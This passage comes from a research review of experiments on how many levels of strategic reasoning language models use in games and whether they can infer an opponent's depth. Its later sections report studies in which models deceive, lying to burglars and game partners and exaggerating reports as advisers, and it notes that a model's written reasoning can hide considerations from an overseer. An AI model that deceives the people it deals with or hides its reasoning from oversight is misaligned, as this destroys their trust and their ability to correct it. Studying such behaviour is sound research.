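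To rule this out, Zhang and Sarkar define a condition called level-K distinguishability. Let a(0) be the level-0 action and a(k) the best reply to a(k−1). A game meets the condition up to depth K if the actions a(0), a(1), …, a(K) are all different. The negotiation game fails at K = 2, as does a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where players at level 1 and level 2 both defect. In any game with a finite number of actions, the sequence must eventually repeat one, so the game can measure depth only up to some maximum.

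The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a player can choose the level-4 action without reasoning through four levels. The player might choose it because it is a lucky number, or might spot a pattern in the first few replies and continue it without working out the rest. In the redesigned 11–20 game, the replies run 70, 68, 66 and so on, so anyone who sees that each step subtracts two can go straight to the tenth.

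### The Ring 11–20 game

Zhang and Sarkar designed another game to prevent this shortcut. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. Each player earns points equal to their number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number and another 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's.

A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A player at any higher level expects both neighbours to pick the same number, c, and has three replies worth comparing:

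- c − 3 wins the larger bonus and pays c + 7.
- c + 7 wins the smaller bonus and pays c + 10, but is available only if c is 13 or less.
- 20 normally wins no bonus and pays 20.

If c is 14 or more, the best reply is c − 3, which yields at least 21. If c is 11, 12 or 13, the best reply is c + 7, which yields at least 21, while c − 3 yields at most 20. Applying these two rules repeatedly, starting from 20, produces the whole sequence.

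| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number picked | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 18 | 15 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| Points if both neighbours are one level lower | – | 27 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 25 | 22 | 22 | 26 | 23 |

The best reply to 13, the level-9 choice, is 20, which is also the level-0 choice. Level 10 therefore looks the same as level 0, and the game can distinguish levels only up to 9. A player who keeps subtracting 3 makes a mistake at level 4, picking 8 instead of 18.

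### When the prompt gives the opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro on the Ring game, the redesigned 11–20 game, an auction and a demand game. In the auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. A level-0 player bids nothing, and the bid rises by one with each level. In the demand game, players ask for part of a prize of 20. If their demands total more than 20, the player who asked for less gets 80 per cent of that demand and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player asks for 20, and the demand falls by one with each level to 11 at level 9, then to 9 at level 10.

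The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct depths ranged from 1 to 10. Each model played each combination of game and depth 20 times. The table shows how often each model chose exactly the right action when the prompt described the opponent's level. The Ring figures leave out depth 10, where the correct answer is also the level-0 answer.

| Model | 11–20 | Auction | Demand | Ring |
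|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0% | 92.5% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5% | 91.0% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5% | 87.5% | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 54.0% | 49.0% | 41.1% |

The Ring results are the hardest for a sceptic to explain. A model could not have memorised the sequence from older papers or extended it from its first few numbers. Qwen and DeepSeek were still right about as often as in the other games, so they must have worked out most of the replies.

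Sonnet was within one level of the right answer at least 91 per cent of the time in every game. Beyond depth 4, it usually stopped one level short. In the 11–20 game, a level-5 opponent asks for 60, and the best request against it is 58, which earns 82. A player who stops one level short also asks for 60 and earns only 60, so a small miscount can substantially reduce the payoff.

To find the cause, Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, copy out the chain of numbers in each piece of written reasoning. They then checked whether each number was a best reply to the one before. Sonnet's individual replies were nearly always correct, but its chains were too short.

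Sonnet's mistakes from depth 5 onward may come from misreading the prompt, because the wording changed at that depth. For depths 1 to 4, the prompt described the opponent in words, such as "a basic strategic thinker", and explained what that opponent expected. From depth 5, it gave the opponent's level as a number and defined the levels. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth. If Sonnet miscounts numbered levels, its poor scores don't show that it finds the longer chains harder to calculate.

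### When the model sees only past choices

In a second version of the experiment, the prompt didn't mention levels. The model could instead look up 30 of the opponent's choices from earlier games. Zhang and Sarkar generated these choices with some randomness:

P(s) ∝ exp(λ · u(s))

Here u(s) is the payoff of choice s against the player one level below, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A higher λ (lambda) makes the opponent more consistent. With λ at 1 or 3, the records were noisy and accuracy fell. The table gives the results for λ = 10, the most consistent opponents.

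| Model | 11–20 | Auction | Demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 90.5% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 80.5% | 18.0% | 0.5% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0% | 14.0% | 2.0% | 61.1% |

Accuracy ranged from about 90 per cent to under 3 per cent, but neither the high nor the low scores are good evidence of how well models infer a level.

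In the 11–20 game, the formula makes a level-5 opponent choose 60 about 93 per cent of the time, so around 28 of the 30 numbers in the record are 60. A model can choose 58 in response to that record with no information about levels. Zhang and Sarkar count that choice as depth 6, but it takes only one step of reasoning. A player who tracks only the opponent's most common choice would score just as well.

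In the auction, a level-5 opponent bids 5 about 63 per cent of the time and usually bids higher otherwise. The scoring counts 6, the best reply to a bid of 5, as correct. But against the whole record, a bid of 7 earns 3.9 points on average and a bid of 6 only 3.0. In the demand game, the answer scored as correct against a level-5 opponent is 14, which earns about 5.5, while a demand of 12 earns 8.4. A model that replied well to everything in the record would therefore be marked wrong, by one level in the auction and by two in the demand game. The near misses fit this explanation. If answers one level off also count as correct, accuracy rises to between 78 and 90 per cent in the auction but stays at 6 per cent or less in the demand game.

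### Failures at depths 1 and 10

The models did especially badly at both ends of the range. At depth 1, they correctly recognised that the opponent wasn't reasoning, but chose actions several levels too deep. At depth 10, they identified the opponent's level almost exactly, but often gave the level-0 answer. In the 11–20 game, they asked for 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials.

Zhang and Sarkar treat these choices as failures to act on a correct belief, but the payoffs suggest that many of them were sensible. A level-0 opponent in this version chooses at random, whereas the prompts in the first version described a player who always makes the same naive choice. Against an auction opponent who bids this way, a bid of 10 earns 1.45 points on average, while the supposedly correct bid of 1 earns 0.64.

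Something similar happens at depth 10. A level-9 opponent in the 11–20 game asks for 52 about 76 per cent of the time. Asking for 50 earns a bonus of 24 whenever the opponent asks for 52, for an average of about 68.3 points. Asking for 70 earns at least 70 every time. The models that defaulted to 70 earned more than they would have by giving the "correct" answer of 50.

### Whether written reasoning explains the choice

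Even when an action fits only one level, a sceptic can ask whether the model took that many steps to reach it. Zhang and Sarkar compared the depth implied by each model's action with the depth implied by its stated belief about the opponent. When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the two were almost identical at every depth from 1 to 10.

That agreement is somewhat overstated because the comparison leaves out trials in which either depth was unclear, and depth is more likely to be unclear when the reasoning is confused. The agreement also doesn't show that the written reasoning caused the choice, since a model could choose a number first and then write reasoning that leads to it.

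In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) tested for this in a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against simple programs. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and measured which action it would then choose and how it would classify its opponent. They also removed sentences one at a time to see how the rest of the reasoning changed.

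The model's belief about its opponent typically settled 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning when the opponent always defected, and 88 per cent of the way through when the opponent copied the model's previous move. Its choice of action settled at 98 per cent, so in these games the model was evidently not using its reasoning to justify a decision it had already made.

An overseer who read only the model's text would still have missed some considerations and learned of at least one other late. In one round, Das and Dube could detect the word "exploit" in the model's internal activity 605 tokens before the model wrote it.

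Stated beliefs can also be less accurate than the information inside the model. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activity of three open language models. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the language models' own answers. The language models' actions often didn't follow from either their stated beliefs or the beliefs decoded by the probes. Choosing the best action for the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games.

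This seems to contradict the close agreement that Zhang and Sarkar found, but the tasks were different. Sobotka and colleagues used matrix games and told the model to reply with only the letter of its action, while Zhang and Sarkar told their models to show all their reasoning before acting. Writing out a belief first may help a model act on it, so agreement in one setting is weak evidence of agreement in the other.

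Zhang and Sarkar also looked for reasoning about the opponent's beliefs, such as "the opponent expects me to choose 60". The table shows accuracy with and without such a statement, for trials in which models saw only past choices.

| Model | Accuracy with such a statement | Accuracy without one | Share of trials with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 21.4% | 10.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20.6% | 15.7% | 39.3% |
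| Qwen 3.6 27B | 29.6% | 12.4% | 28.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 19.3% | 6.0% |

Every model was more accurate when it reasoned this way, but the reasoning may not be the cause. Models may write such statements more often in easier games or when the record is clearer. The pattern does not hold across models, since Sonnet made these statements least often but had the highest overall accuracy, about 21 per cent, against 17 or 18 per cent for the others. The accuracy figures also depend on the doubtful scoring of the auction and the demand game.

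### Depth on request

The sceptical case holds up well against many of the older results, but the claim that language models can't reason through many steps is wrong. Two of the four models did so in a game designed so that neither memory nor guessing would be enough to succeed.

It is still unclear how deeply models reason when nobody asks for a particular depth. In the most convincing trials, the prompt told the model to act as a rational game-theory player and think step by step. It also gave the opponent's level and described level 0, so the model only had to carry out the right number of replies. An agent deciding whether to lie also has to choose how far to reason, usually with much less information.

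The Ring game could directly measure how deeply a model reasons by default if researchers gave the model the rules but left out the description of its neighbours and the record of their past play. A pick of 14 would then suggest level 2, and a pick of 15 level 5. Zhang and Sarkar didn't run this version, so their results only show how deeply the four models can reason when asked.

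## Whether a model can work out how deep its opponent is

A player who can calculate ten successive best replies still has to work out how many to use against a particular opponent. The three views of depth differ on whether language models can do this. A model with a fixed level doesn't estimate its opponent's depth, while a model that adapts to its opponent has to infer that depth from the opponent's behaviour. The sceptic's best evidence doesn't settle the question. Zhang and Sarkar showed that models can reason to a stated depth, but their test with 30 past choices was a poor measure of whether models can infer it.

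### Forecast, reply and payoff

To play well, a player has to forecast what the opponent will do and choose the best reply to that forecast. The payoff depends on what the opponent actually does. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured these steps separately in a game of hide-and-seek. Both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. A player who tosses a coin scores zero on average.

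With only two actions, a seeker chooses the better one whenever its forecast falls on the right side of one half. If the opponent will choose 1 with a probability of 0.55, seekers who forecast 0.55 and 0.95 both choose 1 and win 55 per cent of the time, although the second has badly misjudged the opponent. Payoffs are also noisy. Over 50 rounds, a seeker with this win rate gains 5 points on average, while luck typically moves the total by about 7.

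Xie and colleagues therefore scored forecasts directly, using the average squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. They knew the true probability in every round because the opponents were programs.

### How k-ToM opponents learn

The main opponents were k-ToM players. The simplest, 0-ToM, assumes that the other player has some tendency to choose 1, and that this tendency may drift over time. After every round, it updates its estimate of the tendency and its uncertainty about that estimate. A 0-ToM seeker that has mostly seen 1 will mostly choose 1.

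A 1-ToM player assumes that its opponent is 0-ToM. It uses its own past moves to work out what such a learner would now expect, predicts the learner's choice and responds to it. A 2-ToM player considers both 0-ToM and 1-ToM opponents possible and keeps updating the probability of each. It corresponds to level 3 but plays more like level 2 when it is nearly sure that its opponent is 0-ToM.

Xie and colleagues needed 2 numbers to describe the state of a 0-ToM player, 13 for a 1-ToM player and 37 for a 2-ToM player. They also showed that two players can expect the same next move and still respond differently. To follow such an opponent over many rounds, a model would need to track more than what the opponent currently expects.

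### Larger models and more reasoning

Each model played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each condition. The prompt gave the rules and all previous rounds but didn't describe the opponent.

Larger models did not do steadily better. Against 2-ToM, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged −4.9 points as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version averaged −13.0 and −16.1. With a score of −16.1, the larger model won only about a third of the rounds, whereas choosing at random would have won about half.

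More reasoning did not consistently help either. The table shows average points per match for models playing as the hider. The win-stay/lose-shift opponent repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss.

| Model and reasoning setting | Win-stay/lose-shift | 1-ToM | 2-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | +28.6 | −6.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | +33.9 | −4.3 | −3.0 |
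| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | +30.4 | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, thinking on | +43.9 | – | −1.8 |

Reasoning seemed to help Gemma, which won 31 per cent of rounds against 2-ToM without it and 48 per cent with it, although the two runs differed in other ways. With reasoning, Gemma kept 2-ToM from exploiting it but still did not exploit 2-ToM.

The models could find and use a simple pattern. In one role, Qwen2.5-72B scored 48 out of 50 in every match against the win-stay/lose-shift opponent. The k-ToM players were harder to beat, but their choices were far from random. In one set of recorded games, their probability of choosing 1 was typically about 24 percentage points above or below 50%, so a good forecaster could have gained a lot by predicting them.

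### Better play without better forecasts

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games labelled with the best action. With this training, the model's average score against 2-ToM rose from −13.5 to 2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A second version, which also learned to write down the opponent's type and next move, improved in both roles too.

These gains are weak evidence that the model had learned to read its opponent. Most of the improvement was from heavy losses to about zero, and a player can get to zero just by becoming unpredictable.

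The forecasts support this interpretation. On six recorded games, the second version's forecast error was 0.131, down from 0.168 before training, but answering "one half" every time would have given 0.052. Xie and colleagues took these forecasts from the probabilities the model gave to the digits 0 and 1, so the model might have done better if they had asked it for a number.

In a test of another training method, reinforcement learning, the seeker's average score rose from −13.7 to −4.3 while its accuracy in predicting the opponent's moves fell from 70 to 60 per cent. This shows that a model can score better while predicting its opponent less accurately, though the test covered only six matches per role.

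A model can also fail at the second step, choosing the reply. In one analysis, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B named the right reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as hider, but in only 394 of 1,000 as seeker. It seems to have usually chosen the opposite of its prediction in both roles, which is right only for a hider. After one reinforcement-learning run, the model's stated predictions, replies and final actions were consistent more than 99 per cent of the time, but its predictions were still worse than a constant guess, and it lost more rounds than it won.

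### Using a belief and inferring one

Xie and colleagues then tested GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to medium, on recorded games. Its answers could not affect how these games continued, so every condition used the same evidence.

GPT-5.4 could do the calculations. Its forecast was within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 decisions when the prompt gave the opponent's exact rules and GPT-5.4's own previous description of the opponent's state.

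GPT-5.4 did much worse without the rules. In 24 ten-round games, Xie and colleagues asked it to estimate the probability that the opponent assigned to the other player choosing 1. Its mean squared error over 216 decisions was 0.0272, compared with 0.0126 for always guessing one half. These correspond to typical errors of about 16 and 11 percentage points.

The constant guess is hard to beat because the opponents' beliefs never moved far from one half. GPT-5.4's estimates may have risen and fallen with the true beliefs but exaggerated the changes. So the result shows that its estimates were unreliable, but not that it had learned nothing about its opponents.

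The recorded rounds contained useful information. A separate predictor, trained on other games, forecast the opponents' actions from the same histories with an error of 0.019, against 0.059 for GPT-5.4. But the predictor had an advantage because it had already learned how these particular opponents behave. Asking GPT-5.4 to estimate the opponent's belief before forecasting its action made no clear difference. In a smaller test, asking for a more deeply nested belief or letting the model keep its earlier answers also made no clear difference.

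Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's actual belief. Over 54 decisions from six games, it chose the best action 66.7 per cent of the time with only its own estimate of that belief and 96.3 per cent with the actual one. Beliefs taken from other games led to worse choices than the actual ones, so the improvement depended on having the correct value.

GPT-5.4 didn't need deep reasoning to use that number, because in both roles the right action is the one the opponent considers less likely. A seeker that thinks the hider will probably choose 1 will lean towards 1, so the hider should choose 0. A hider that thinks the seeker will probably choose 1 will lean towards 0, so the seeker should also choose 0. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule like this could explain the result.

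Training can partly teach a model to infer what kind of opponent it faces. After Qwen2.5-7B had learned to forecast opponents' actions, its error was 0.012 when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings and 0.052 when it didn't. Further training with these details left out of half the examples reduced the error without them to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of training with the details always included. Forecasts improved for 1-ToM and 2-ToM opponents but got worse for 0-ToM opponents.

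### How GPT-5 could still win

These results seem to conflict with Sohail and colleagues' report that GPT-5 beat rock-paper-scissors programs at three different levels, but the experiments differed in several ways that could explain the contrast.

One difference is that GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors at medium reasoning effort, while GPT-5.4 played its live hide-and-seek matches with effort set to "none". Xie and colleagues used medium effort only for the recorded games. Asking GPT-5.4 to write down a prediction and a best reply before acting raised its live score against 2-ToM by 9.0 points as hider and 1.7 as seeker, though the seeker gain could be due to chance. The live results are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 plays when it can reason freely.

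The opponents also differed in that each rock-paper-scissors program stayed at one level, while a 2-ToM player keeps changing its estimate of its opponent. GPT-5 might have found a pattern in its opponent's recent moves without working out the opponent's depth, much as other models did against the win-stay/lose-shift player.

GPT-5 usually had more evidence as well. It played 40 rounds and could see the last ten, while GPT-5.4 saw between one and nine earlier rounds. A live player can also try a move to see how the opponent responds, which isn't possible in a recorded game.

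The two studies also measured beliefs differently. Sohail and colleagues estimated GPT-5's beliefs from its choices, while Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to state its beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues found that models often hold more accurate information about an opponent than they report, so GPT-5.4 may have inferred more than it stated.

More rounds don't always help a model judge its opponent. Sobotka and colleagues compared changes in the beliefs they decoded from three open models with the changes that probability theory requires. The two matched closely early on, but by round 10 of the matrix games their correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. The models also had trouble combining clues. When each of two types of opponent had one fixed strategy, the larger models identified the type with more than 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type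 used different strategies in "blue" and "red" rounds.

GPT-5's wins are good evidence that it adapts to its opponents, but much weaker evidence that it works out how deeply they reason. A better test would have one model play live against both kinds of opponent at the same reasoning effort, and would score its forecast in every round.

### Guessing depth from a description

A model may also have a useful idea of its opponent's depth before the first move. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) studied this by separating what eight models believed about an opponent from how well they responded to it in the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and an unnamed game with six actions for each player.

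In the unnamed game, both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the pair of actions they choose. A row player whose reasoning starts from a random opponent picks action C at level 1, then B, D, E, F and A at levels 2 to 6. Each of these levels has a different action, and a model can't rely on a published solution.

When the prompt gave the opponent's level, most of the models could find the best reply even at deep levels. In the beauty contest, many of their mistakes were arithmetic. When the models chose their own depth in that game, six of the eight most often stopped at level 3 or 4. Some reasoned past the level they finally chose, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on did so in 37 per cent of its runs.

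Changing the description of the opponent had a large effect. The table gives the most common level for six of the models in the beauty contest.

| Model | No description | Human | Language model | Expert | "Yourself" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
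| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek V3 | Equilibrium | 4 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Equilibrium | 2 | Equilibrium | 5 | Equilibrium |

Some models reasoned that other language models had learned from human text and would therefore play about one level above people. Playing at level 2 or 3 against people is sensible, since the best guess against Nagel's students was close to level 2. The assumptions about language models are less reliable, because five of the eight models went straight to the equilibrium against another language model, while the other three stopped at level 3 or 4. Knowing that an opponent is a language model is therefore a poor guide to its depth.

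These are beliefs about a category of player, and the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have revised them after seeing an opponent play differently.

### Keeping notes on opponents

An agent that meets the same opponents repeatedly could keep notes on them. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 20 sessions of poker, each 100 hands long. In half the sessions, each agent could keep notes in a file between hands. In the other half, the agents were told not to create or read files. The study also varied whether the agents received advice on poker strategy.

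Another copy of the model graded the notes on a scale from 0 (nothing about any particular opponent) to 5 (what an opponent thinks of the agent). Agents with files reached grades 3 to 5, usually within 20 hands, while those without files stayed at 0. Poker advice made little difference to the grades. Lin and Hou concluded that memory is necessary and sufficient for this kind of opponent modelling.

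The design doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The graders looked for opponent models in the agents' files, so an agent without files would have scored 0 however much it thought about its opponents.

The grades also aren't levels of reasoning in the sense used here. One note with the top grade reads: "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through." This is level 2 reasoning, because the player exploits its opponent's impression of its past behaviour.

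The agents' play is better evidence that the notes mattered. Agents with files followed a standard chart for opening moves about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those without. But their descriptions of opponents were correct in only 55.4 per cent of 56 cases, which is not significantly better than chance. Stronger descriptions did tend to be about players who behaved more unusually. Since every player was a copy of the same model, there may have been few lasting differences for the agents to find.

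Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, made little use of its opponents' behaviour in poker. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 of its estimates of what its opponent might hold. On average, the estimates were slightly closer to a calculation that used only the visible cards than to one that also used the opponent's actions.

### Whether nested beliefs measure difficulty

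Levels of reasoning count how many beliefs are nested inside one another. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this count can greatly overstate the difficulty of a problem. One four-layer question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four were in the room when someone moved the cake, and all saw one another watching, that single event settles every layer, and the answer is simply where the cake went.

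You et al. instead count events. For each shorter version of the question (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on), they find the latest event that determines the answer. The number of different events is the question's effective order. In Hi-ToM, a widely used test of nested beliefs, only 3 of the 120 fourth-order questions had an effective order of four. In 85 per cent of the 120, the correct answer was also the answer to a shorter version or the object's actual location.

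They then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depended on a different event, and gave them to four frontier models without special prompting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Average of four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

People also found the questions hard. In a small pilot in which they couldn't reread the stories, they answered a third of the questions correctly, and about 9 per cent of those with four or five layers.

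Many of the models' errors came from combining the events. On the 500 questions based on narratives, the models averaged 55.2 per cent accuracy with step-by-step prompting. Accuracy rose to 76.6 per cent when a model only had to record who had seen or heard about each event and a simple program then looked up the answer.

These questions were about stories, with no payoffs or best replies to calculate, so the results can't be converted into levels of strategic reasoning. But they suggest that success in number games may not carry over to deception. In Zhang and Sarkar's Ring game, everyone knows the same rules, and each step applies the same kind of calculation to the previous answer. A liar knows something that the listener doesn't, and may also have to keep track of what the listener has seen and what the listener thinks the liar knows. Tracking two or three layers of this kind of knowledge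 and belief could be harder for a model than ten steps in the Ring game.

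## Language models as senders and receivers of a single message

A model that reasons several steps ahead in a number game won't necessarily do so when its move is a statement. The simplest test is a game with a single message, like the coin game, in which a sender should lie to a trusting receiver and tell the truth to a suspicious one. Most experiments with language models have studied senders, so they show much less about how far models trust what others tell them.

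### Misleading a burglar

*Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested ten models in July 2023 on short stories with two possible answers. In one story, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms contains an expensive item, and the prompt gives the model the goal of preventing the theft. In the other, the model has to put an "extremely expensive item" label on one of two boxes before a burglar comes in.

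In the first-order version, the burglar has no reason to be suspicious, so the model should point to the wrong room, as a level-1 sender would. In the second-order version, a friend has told the model that the burglar expects a trick. The burglar will presumably go to the room the model doesn't name, so the model should name the right one. This level-2 message uses the truth to deceive, like Kongming's campfires.

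GPT-4 gave the deceptive answer in 98 per cent of the first-order room stories and in all of the label stories. ChatGPT did so in 90 per cent of the room stories and 98 per cent of the label stories. An older GPT-3 model chose the deceptive answer 63 per cent of the time across the tasks, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The journal version, *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 gave the deceptive answer in 71 per cent of the second-order stories when prompted to reason step by step.

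GPT-4 seems to have had more trouble choosing the message than predicting what the listener would do. Hagendorff also asked it where a listener would look after being warned that the speaker planned to recommend the wrong room. GPT-4 answered correctly 95 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent in the label version.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that Hagendorff's prompts supply both the other character's beliefs and the model's goal. The results therefore show that GPT-4 could work out a deceptive action from those facts, but not that it would form a deceptive aim on its own. The second-order prompt also specifies how suspicious the burglar is, much as Zhang and Sarkar's prompts specified the opponent's level.

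It is also unclear why GPT-4 did so much better than GPT-3. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) list larger models, memorization from larger datasets and newer training methods as possible causes in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Later studies of single messages used games with payoffs instead of burglar stories, so they can't show whether newer models would beat GPT-4's 71 per cent. Results from You and colleagues suggest that newer models can still have difficulty with two layers of belief, at least on questions designed to be hard.

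### Lying without a prompt to lie

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested whether models lie when nothing in the prompt suggests it. In their games, two players each picked A or B. The model picked first, then sent a message in its own words before the other player picked. Taylor and Bergen counted a message as deceptive if it named the action the model had not picked.

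The main game was matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player can gain by misleading the other. The comparison games were a stag hunt, in which both players do best by coordinating, and a game in which every payoff was zero. In another version of matching pennies, the other player had already chosen, so the message came too late to affect anything. In a final version, the prompt included the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong."

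Each of eight models played each version 144 times. The table gives the percentage of trials with a deceptive message.

| Model | Matching pennies | Stag hunt | All payoffs zero | Other player chose first | Moral reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
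| Claude Opus | 22 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28 | 24 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49 | 42 | 22 | 17 | 40 |
| All eight | 19 | 15 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The best evidence that these models took the receiver into account is that false messages fell from 19 to 4 per cent when the receiver had already chosen. A level-0 sender, which doesn't think about the receiver, would have no reason to change its message. The remaining false messages can't have helped the sender, so many were probably mistakes.

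The models lied almost as often in the stag hunt as in matching pennies, which is harder to explain. Some of these lies may have been careless, but others may have been sensible. In many versions of the game, a player who has picked the safe option earns more if the other player goes for the stag, and so gains by claiming to have gone for the stag too.

A lie in matching pennies fits level 1, since it works on a receiver who believes it. Trials without a lie are less informative, because the model may have been at level 0 or level 2, it may have been unwilling to lie, or its message may not have named an action. Llama 3 70B lied about half the time, as a player following the equilibrium would if every message named an action. But it made false statements in 22 per cent of the games with nothing at stake, so at least some of its lies were probably errors.

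Taylor and Bergen conclude that models with better reasoning ability tend to deceive more. They measured that ability by scores on a mathematics test, and only seven of the models had comparable scores. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet scored almost the same, 40.9 and 40.5 per cent, yet Haiku lied in 2 of its 144 matching-pennies trials and Sonnet in 41. Reasoning ability therefore can't be the only factor in how often a model deceives. The experiment also measured only what the models sent and didn't test whether a receiver would have believed them.

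### Advisers who want a higher number

The game in which a sender exaggerates a quantity is more informative, because a single message can reveal the sender's exact level. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, had eight models play the sender in this game. The sender sees a number ω (omega), drawn at random between 0 and 1, and sends a short message. The receiver then chooses an action a. For a bias b, the payoffs are

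receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The receiver does best by choosing the true number, and the sender wants the receiver to choose a number that is higher by a bias, b. Suppose the true number is 0.50 and the bias is 0.12, so the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.62. A level-1 sender reports 0.62. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to subtract 0.12, so it reports 0.74. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender says only that the number is between 0.26 and 1, and the receiver chooses the midpoint, 0.63.

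The researchers specified the design and four of the models in advance: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They later added four reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They used five levels of bias and three main prompts: a neutral one, one instructing the model to maximize its own payoff, and one stating that accurate and honest communication was important.

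Every model reported the true number when there was no bias. When there was one, the models added it to the true number. At a bias of 0.01, for example, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Nearly all of these reports were therefore false as statements about the true number.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues didn't estimate levels, but adding the bias once is what a level-1 sender would do. The reasoning models exaggerated as much as the others, although reasoning models took more steps than standard ones in most of Kader and Lee's beauty contests.

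The table compares the models' messages with the most informative equilibrium. Information runs from 0, when messages reveal nothing, to 1, when they fully reveal the number. The models' figures exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which often broke the format rules. The last two columns show the sender's average loss, which is its payoff with the sign reversed.

| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in models' messages | Sender's loss if the receiver learns the number | Sender's loss in equilibrium |
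|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0064 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0144 | 0.0496 |

The models revealed far more about the true number than the equilibrium allows, as people also do in such games. Their exaggeration would have worked perfectly on a trusting receiver, but the receiver here was a statistical program that had learned how each model's messages related to the true number. Like a level-1 receiver, it could subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. Because the program was fitted to the messages, we can't infer from its behaviour how much a language model would trust them.

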